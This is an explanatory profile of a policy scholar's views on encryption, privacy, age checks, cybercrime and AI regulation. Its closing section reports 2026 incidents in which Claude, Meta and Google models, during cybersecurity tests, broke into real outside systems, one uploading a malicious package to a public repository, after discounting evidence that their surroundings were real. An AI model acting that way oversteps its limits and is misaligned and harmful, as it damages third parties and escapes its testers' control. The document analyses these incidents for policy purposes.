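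Business groups began a new campaign the same day. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted the protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). As of 23 November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). In early December 2026, companies still have its protection, but perhaps only for a few more days.

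### Encryption and government backdoors

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the people in the conversation hold the keys, so the company running the service can't read their messages. A backdoor is a deliberate way for the government to get around this encryption.

Tews has favoured strong encryption since at least 2014. When Google and Yahoo announced that year that they would encrypt email, she credited consumer demand and hoped for more tools to protect messages from "hackers and governments". She also wanted the companies to teach users multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

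In the 2025 interview with Forcepoint, she called a government backdoor "insane". She argued that nobody can build one for the authorities alone, because criminals and foreign spies will "hammer on it until they can open it." One of her examples was a secret British order to Apple, which became public in early 2025. The order concerned encrypted data that customers store in Apple's cloud, which can include copies of their messages, though she described it as an attempt to remove encryption from messages in the UK. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest cloud encryption from British customers.

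Her other example was Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that she said had collected officials' data through a portal the government required telephone companies to maintain. A 1994 law does require carriers to build in a means of wiretapping, and US agencies confirmed that the hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance. But the group also exploited ordinary flaws in network equipment, so the case is better evidence that surveillance systems attract spies than that the wiretapping system let them in. Tews also cited Jeff Greene, then a senior official at CISA, who advised people to encrypt their communications so that hackers inside the network could not read them.

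Police and intelligence agencies point out that judges have long been able to authorise wiretaps and searches. A warrant is just as lawful when messages are end-to-end encrypted, but the company has no readable messages to hand over. Investigators say they lose evidence of child abuse, terrorism and organised crime as a result, and that records of who contacted whom are no substitute for what people said. Some officials also deny that access requires weaker encryption. In 2018 two officials from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging service could secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, leaving the encryption itself intact.

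Tews's objection still applies to that proposal, even though it doesn't break the encryption. The service would need a hidden way to add listeners to anyone's conversation, and a hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of it could use it too. Her argument is the stronger one on security, and Salt Typhoon makes it harder to believe that governments can keep such a system to themselves. But her position still leaves police without evidence in some serious cases, even when they have a valid warrant.

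### Privacy and data protection

Tews separates privacy from data protection. "I think privacy is a feeling," she told Forcepoint, and she considers it hard to regulate. She described friends in their thirties who share their location all evening so they can find one another in bars, but firmly object to giving out other information. She supports data protection, which deals with more concrete matters, such as what information should be available, when and to whom.

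She thinks this problem predates AI. An ordinary public search in Washington had recently given her a list of email addresses under her name, two of which were not hers. Before the internet, she pointed out, telephone companies left a directory of names and numbers on everyone's doorstep. In her view, the country never properly reconsidered which information should be public once computers made it so easy to find.

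European Union law makes a similar distinction, protecting private life and personal data in separate articles of its Charter of Fundamental Rights. But privacy may be easier to regulate than Tews suggests. American judges have long asked whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", which depends on what society accepts and not only on how one person feels. A law concerned mainly with security also wouldn't address the harm done when a company guards its data perfectly but uses it to track and profile people.

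Tews wants one national privacy law. She complained that Europe was pulling American companies towards its rules, which it applied unevenly, while California's rules were becoming the national standard by default. This goes further than her position in 2014, when she responded to a White House report on big data. She asked then why people gave away valuable information so freely, and urged them to consider the consequences first.

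She did not say in the interview whether a national law should override state laws, or whether individuals could sue under it. Both questions caused problems for earlier federal privacy bills. Her complaint about California suggests she would want Congress to override the states. Many privacy groups would resist this because states are often the more active enforcers. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* raises a similar objection to a separate Senate proposal, which would limit both the liability of major technology firms and states' authority to act against them.

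### Age checks

By January 2026, 25 states had active laws requiring pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages, and many had also restricted minors' use of social media. Tews told Forcepoint that the trouble with such laws is that "you have to gather more information to know less information". To keep out a 14-year-old, a site must also check its adult users, perhaps by asking for a driving licence or a photograph of their face. It then holds far more information about them than whether they are old enough. Some companies promise to delete the data, but she believes most don't, and that outside data firms usually sell it. The result is a "honey pot", a store of information valuable enough to attract thieves.

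Children's data is especially useful to criminals, she said, because it is "clean". A child normally has no credit record, so a thief can open accounts in the child's name and nobody may notice for years. She gave the example of a student who applies to college and discovers a home loan in their name.

Her worry has good support. Masnick, in *age assurance*, a collection of posts on the opinion site Techdirt, described a breach in September 2026 that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences from an identity-checking company. According to MLex (2025), California's privacy agency had also warned that age checks could lead businesses to collect more personal information from everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, shares her preference for a federal privacy law, though it also objects to age checks on free-speech grounds.

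Supporters of restrictions point to children's mental health and to classrooms that phones have disrupted. Brookings' *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution* criticizes bans but takes these concerns seriously. It reports that more than 90 percent of respondents to a public consultation backed one plan to keep under-16s off social media. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, but that is still a lot of support. Tews's advice to worried parents, in the second part of the Forcepoint interview, was "Don't give your kid a phone," and she has also written a guide to parental controls. But a parent who refuses may leave a child as the only one in class without a phone, while a legal limit would apply to the whole class.

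The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog* offers an answer to her technical objection, arguing that people can now prove their age without disclosing sensitive data. In one method, the zero-knowledge proof, a user shows an identity document once to a trusted issuer and stores a credential on their phone. When a website asks, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the user is over 18, without revealing their name or date of birth. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, replies that somebody still has to inspect the document first, so hackers will attack that stage instead. The risk would be smaller if the issuer were an agency that already held the information, such as the one that issues driving licences.

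The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) falls between the two positions. It finds that the most common systems carry privacy risks because they ask for a name, email address, phone number or image of the user's face, but that safer systems are becoming more widely available. This evidence supports Tews's objection to most current age checks, but not to every possible design.

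The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025), a conservative think tank that advocates for child safety, has another proposal. It wants phones and computers to send each site a signal, 1 for an adult and 0 for a child. Apple, Google and Microsoft already verify many users' identities for purchases and security, so they would need to collect less new data. This would largely answer the honey-pot objection. However, AEI's *Social media* listing includes a March 2025 post by Tews titled *Children's Online Safety Should Rely on Content Providers, Not Device Manufacturers*. Her two positions are hard to reconcile if the law requires reliable age checks, because thousands of sites would have to do the checking. They are easier to reconcile if she expects sites to offer filters and parental controls without verifying anyone's age.

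She returned to the subject twice in autumn 2026. *Social Media Bans for Kids* (Tews, 2026), published on 17 September, was an interview with Josh Tabish about the growing number of proposed bans. AEI published *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?* (2026) on 29 October, a week after a podcast episode on age verification and mobile IDs with Scott Vien, Harry Oppenheimer and Paul Lekas.

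### Online scams and the UN cybercrime convention

Tews has twice interviewed Greg Oslan, who runs the National Cybersecurity Center, about crimes against individuals. The first interview, AEI's *Technology and Vulnerability* (2026), came out in January and dealt with people who skip software updates. The second, in November, covered scams and safer habits online. According to Cyber Florida, Tews complains that most people and organisations are less well protected than they think and that nobody knows whom to call when something goes wrong. Lewis had told her in December 2025 that knowing whom to call was no longer such a problem for companies, which could call CISA and, if a crime was involved, the FBI. An individual who has lost money to a scammer may still find it much harder to get help.

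Many scams cross borders, which is one argument for the UN convention on cybercrime. Governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and the Forcepoint hosts asked Tews about it soon afterwards. She had not yet seen the news but told them, "I'm sure I'm not going to like it." She said she would first check whether China and Russia had signed, and would oppose the convention if they had.

Her distrust came from earlier UN talks on cybersecurity, where, she said, Russia had presented its proposals as a defence of the homeland but really wanted to cut its citizens off from the global internet. She accepted that the stated aim of protecting people from criminals and scams sounded reasonable. China and Russia did sign the treaty, and the United States did not. But the European Union also signed, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of whether the treaty would help police catch scammers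 or help governments monitor their critics.

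## Artificial intelligence policy at AEI

Tews's main argument about artificial intelligence is that the law should address its harmful results and not regulate its design. She explained this most fully in the two-part interview with Forcepoint, recorded shortly before 14 November 2025. In 2026 she also wrote about the security risks of newer models.

### Outcome-based regulation

"You need to regulate towards an outcome, not the tech," Tews told the hosts. She argued that rules about a particular technology go out of date. Officials require a certain platform without knowing how long the requirement will last, and years later everybody is looking for a way around it.

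She also thinks most of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal. If consumer law forbids something, it forbids doing it with AI as well, so "we don't need brand new laws for artificial intelligence." She wants legislators to fix only the "delta", the places where analogue-era laws don't fit a digital economy. She named Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as her main guide on the subject. That July, AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) had similarly argued that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such.

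Tews did not work through a case in the interview, but voice cloning is a useful one. Suppose a fraudster copies a young man's voice from an online video, phones his grandmother with the cloned voice and persuades her to send $5,000 for bail. Several existing laws apply:

- The federal wire fraud statute makes it a crime to use interstate communications in a scheme to get money by deception. It makes no difference whether software or a human mimic produced the voice.
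- The Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer laws prohibit deceptive business practices of any kind.
- If the fraudster places such calls in bulk, a 1991 law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that this wording includes voices made with AI.

The 2024 ruling is close to what Tews has in mind, because an agency clarified an old law and Congress did not have to write a new one.

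The company that sold the cloning tool is harder to hold liable, because wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, which a software company usually doesn't have. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed making suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their product for illegal impersonation. Tews would probably find that easier to accept than a rule on how to build voice software, because it would apply equally to someone selling fake letterheads. But a court deciding what a voice-cloning company had "reason to know" would soon ask what safeguards a careful company builds in, which is a question about the technology. Laws against the outcome also do little for the grandmother if the caller is abroad and the police never find him.

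### Fear of AI and the safety summits

In the interview, Tews called fearmongering about AI "really unnecessary" because people were not yet using most of the technology. She was also sceptical of the marketing, joking that even her new golf clubs were labelled AI-enabled.

She also criticized the international summits on AI safety. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Tews thought at the time that it was a smart way for Britain to attract companies by offering lighter rules than the EU's. But she told Forcepoint that many of the ideas were "really nanny state rules" for something that had barely been "out of the box" for a year, and that she was fairly content when the Trump administration backed out. She said the second summit was in Singapore, but it was in Seoul.

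She overstates what the summits did. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration in which they recognised the risks and promised to cooperate. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Neither document was legally binding, so the summits produced something close to the voluntary guidance Tews says she wants.

### Voluntary guidance

Tews would like AI to have "rules of the road" similar to the internet's, as guidance rather than fixed standards. She mentioned the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers write many of the internet's technical specifications. No law requires companies to follow them, but a company that ignores them may not be able to make its products communicate with others. Safety guidance lacks this incentive, because a model can connect to other software just as well without having been tested for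 safety.

Tews worries that AI agents are ignoring one form of voluntary guidance. A website's owner can post a small file called robots.txt that asks automated programs not to copy its pages. She said the "polite people" used to respect it, but AI agents are now "just brute forcing right through that." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a wider shift toward software dealing with other software without a person overseeing each step. The IETF is developing a clearer way for owners to say whether AI companies may use their material, but this would also be a request.

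Tews suggested to a lawyer that copyright holders should write off whatever AI companies had already taken and focus on new work from 2026 on. This was too pessimistic, since in September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors relied on ordinary copyright law, so the settlement supports her larger claim that existing law can be applied to AI companies.

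### Agents, passwords and personal data

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a holiday. Tews imagined asking several agents to plan a New Year's trip to Scotland. They would need her passwords and sometimes the two-factor codes that websites send to her phone. She would have to pass on each code, let the agents read her messages, or turn off two-factor authentication while they worked. She described herself as very permissive about new technology, but wanted someone to think this problem through before agents became common.

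The US National Institute of Standards and Technology shares the concern, warning that people commonly give agents their login details, which makes it hard to verify who is acting and what they are allowed to do. It is safer for the user to sign in personally and grant the agent a limited permission that she can cancel later, such as permission to spend up to $500 on one site.

On 17 February 2026 NIST launched a project on standards for AI agents, according to FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) notes that controlling access and monitoring software are old problems, but that agents bring new ones. Some advocates of AI adoption also want standards. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood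 (2026) wants the government to promote strong security standards because agents' unpredictable behaviour is slowing their adoption. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, which suits Tews, but they apply to the technology itself.

She was also uneasy about how little people know about what AI companies do with their data. She advised companies to "just tell people what you're doing". She suggested that every app list the three or five uses of data most likely to alarm its customers, and alert them when these change. She gave Meta credit for announcing that it would use people's AI conversations for advertising, though she doubted the plan was a good idea.

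Tews said most people would agree to almost anything for a 10 percent discount. If so, disclosure alone may not protect them much. The settings are also confusing. She said she pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and has told it not to collect her data, a choice she believed free users didn't have. But OpenAI has let free users keep their conversations out of training since 2023. If a specialist who reads terms of service for a living can miss this, ordinary customers probably do too.

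### Lawmakers and state AI laws

After years of explaining the internet to legislators, Tews thinks many of them still regulate technology they don't understand. She said some state officials imagine they can keep their data on machines inside Arizona, as if it were the 1970s. In Sri Lanka she met people who wanted a national cloud to keep all their information local. She said they would have had to buy the service from an outside company and find enough electricity on a small island to run it. She later learned the plan's main promoter came from a consulting firm. Her remedy is education, though she admits it needs "an audience that's on receive."

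Tews said the Arizona House of Representatives had invited her to speak about AI and elections on 14 November 2025. After she sent draft testimony, the House asked her to explain how to protect everyone in Arizona from AI. The announced witness list and a press report on the hearing don't name her, and there is no evidence that she testified.

In an interview, Tews compared differing AI laws to the rules on turning right at a red light. Washington, D.C., forbids it and Virginia, across the bridge, allows it, so drivers have to remember where they are. She did not say in the interview whether Congress should override state AI laws.

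Organisations close to her have been more explicit. The R Street Institute urged Congress to act before an "onslaught of confusing state-based rules". Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, whose board Tews chairs, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would require a deal between the parties. He was writing about the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat that would create a national framework. Neither text is evidence of Tews's own view.

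Critics of preemption worry about what would replace the state laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted in November 2025 that Senator Ted Cruz had promised to revive a failed ban on state AI laws. He had also proposed letting AI companies identify federal rules to suspend. The Institute for Law & AI considers it arguably the most pressing question in AI policy which state laws to displace and what federal rules to replace them with.

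Preemption could also undermine Tews's argument that AI needs few new laws because consumer protection law already covers most harms. Much of that law comes from the states, so preemption would remove some of the protection she relies on unless Congress left those general laws in place.

### Why Europe lags

In an AEI post that a Forcepoint host quoted, Tews wrote that 20 of the world's 25 most valuable technology companies were American and one was European. She also quoted a German bank's remark that Europe leads in regulating AI while other regions lead in developing and profiting from it. But in the Forcepoint interview, she emphasized finance more.

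Tews said that Europeans with good ideas take them to the United States because of differences in how companies are funded. American venture capital investors expect perhaps one in ten of their companies to succeed, and the profits from that one cover the losses on the rest. European companies depend more on banks. A bank that lends to ten start-ups gets only interest from the one that becomes a giant, so it can't afford nine failures. Tews took this comparison from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker.

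The figures are consistent with this. According to CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, American firms have raised $800 billion more in venture capital than European ones, and the United States spends $784 billion a year on research and development, compared with Europe's $410 billion. The Clark Center's *Europe’s Lagging Tech Sector* quotes Draghi's finding that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. The timing also supports her argument, because the gap opened long before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

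But the shortage of capital may be partly a symptom of other problems. Investors prefer companies that can grow quickly, and a European start-up has to deal with different national laws and languages as it expands. Draghi blamed these divisions and heavy regulation as well as finance.

Tews does not want to leave Europe behind, and favours an "ally stack", a set of technologies that America and its partners would build together. In *The Global Rulebook*, an undated CSIS podcast, she discussed the contrast between America's market-driven approach and Europe's emphasis on rights.

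### AI and work

Tews's main concern about jobs is that governments learn of losses too late. At a meeting in January 2025 with AI companies, universities and local officials, she asked what data the officials used to track employment. They mentioned unemployment records, which count people only after they have lost their jobs. She prefers data on how people use AI, which Anthropic has shared with AEI. According to the latest figures she had seen, the heaviest users included writers and marketing staff, who also fear for their jobs. Such data might give earlier warning, but can't show whether employers will use the time saved to cut staff or to produce more.

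Tews wants schools to adjust as the job market changes. She covered this in July 2025 in *Adapting to the AI Era (with Bojan Tunguz and Brent Orrell)*, an episode of her AEI podcast. She uses AI for first drafts and checks the sources it gives.

### The Mythos article and the June 2026 order

By spring 2026 it was harder to claim that most AI was not yet in use. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and could combine several into a working attack. The company withheld the model from general release and gave selected firms access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems first.

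In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Is a Warning*, published on 20 April, Tews (2026) took the danger seriously but blamed old software. Organisations put off replacing outdated code because doing so is expensive and may break other systems. This was tolerable when experts needed a long time to find a flaw. Now AI can find flaws quickly, but people still have to fix them. She wanted the government to make software modernisation a security priority and warned against treating the episode as "merely another AI safety story".

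Modernising old systems would help against any attacker, whatever one thinks of AI regulation. But the defenders got their head start because Anthropic restricted the model. Tews praised the company for this restriction, which a law aimed only at outcomes would not have required. She also expected competitors to develop similar abilities soon, and the next developer might be less careful.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. An earlier version had proposed 90 days. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, published on 9 July, Tews (2026) asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier whether this voluntary arrangement could become coercive. He thought it could, because a president might publicly praise companies that took part and criticise those that didn't. The opinions in the transcript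 are Frazier's, and Tews doesn't say whether she supports the order.

The government had meanwhile applied more direct pressure. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

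### The case for AI-specific rules

Many advocates of AI-specific rules reject Tews's starting point. Just Security, a law and policy site, disputes the idea that governments can regulate AI effectively "on the same terms as other digital technologies". Alondra Nelson was the architect of the Biden administration's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights", according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026). Its non-binding principles called for testing systems before use and telling people when an automated system affects them. The second demand is a good answer to the claim that most harms are already illegal. Lending discrimination is illegal, but a woman whose loan application fails because of biased software can't complain if she never learns that software made the decision.

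Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, has proposed "regulatory markets", which she discussed with Andrew Freedman on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in February 2026. The government would set the results AI companies must achieve, and licensed private regulators would compete to supervise the companies. Her proposal also regulates by outcome, but supervision would begin before anyone was hurt.

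Tews's colleagues at AEI disagree among themselves. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (4 December 2026), Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of the most advanced models. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026) is open to slowing development if China shows similar restraint.

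### When a model causes the harm itself

Tews's argument works best when a person misuses AI, because the law can punish that person. It fits the incidents of summer 2026 less well. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google.

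No statement by Tews on these incidents was found in her AEI articles or the Forcepoint interviews. None was found on catastrophic risk either, or on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. She may have addressed these topics on one of her many podcasts.

Existing law only partly covers the incidents. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and these testers believed they were attacking a simulation. The owner of a damaged system could sue the developer for negligence. The Federal Trade Commission has also used its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices to send subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation supports Tews's view that old laws can apply to new technology,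 although it began only after the break-ins.

AI-specific laws may not cover the incidents either. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and neither has been reported here. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

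Tews could close much of the gap without abandoning her principle. A law could make developers pay for any break-in by their models, whatever they intended, and let them decide how to prevent it. Developers would then have a strong reason to check that a test was cut off from the internet. This would work for damage that a company can afford to repair, but much less well for a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the harm and compensation would come too late for many victims.
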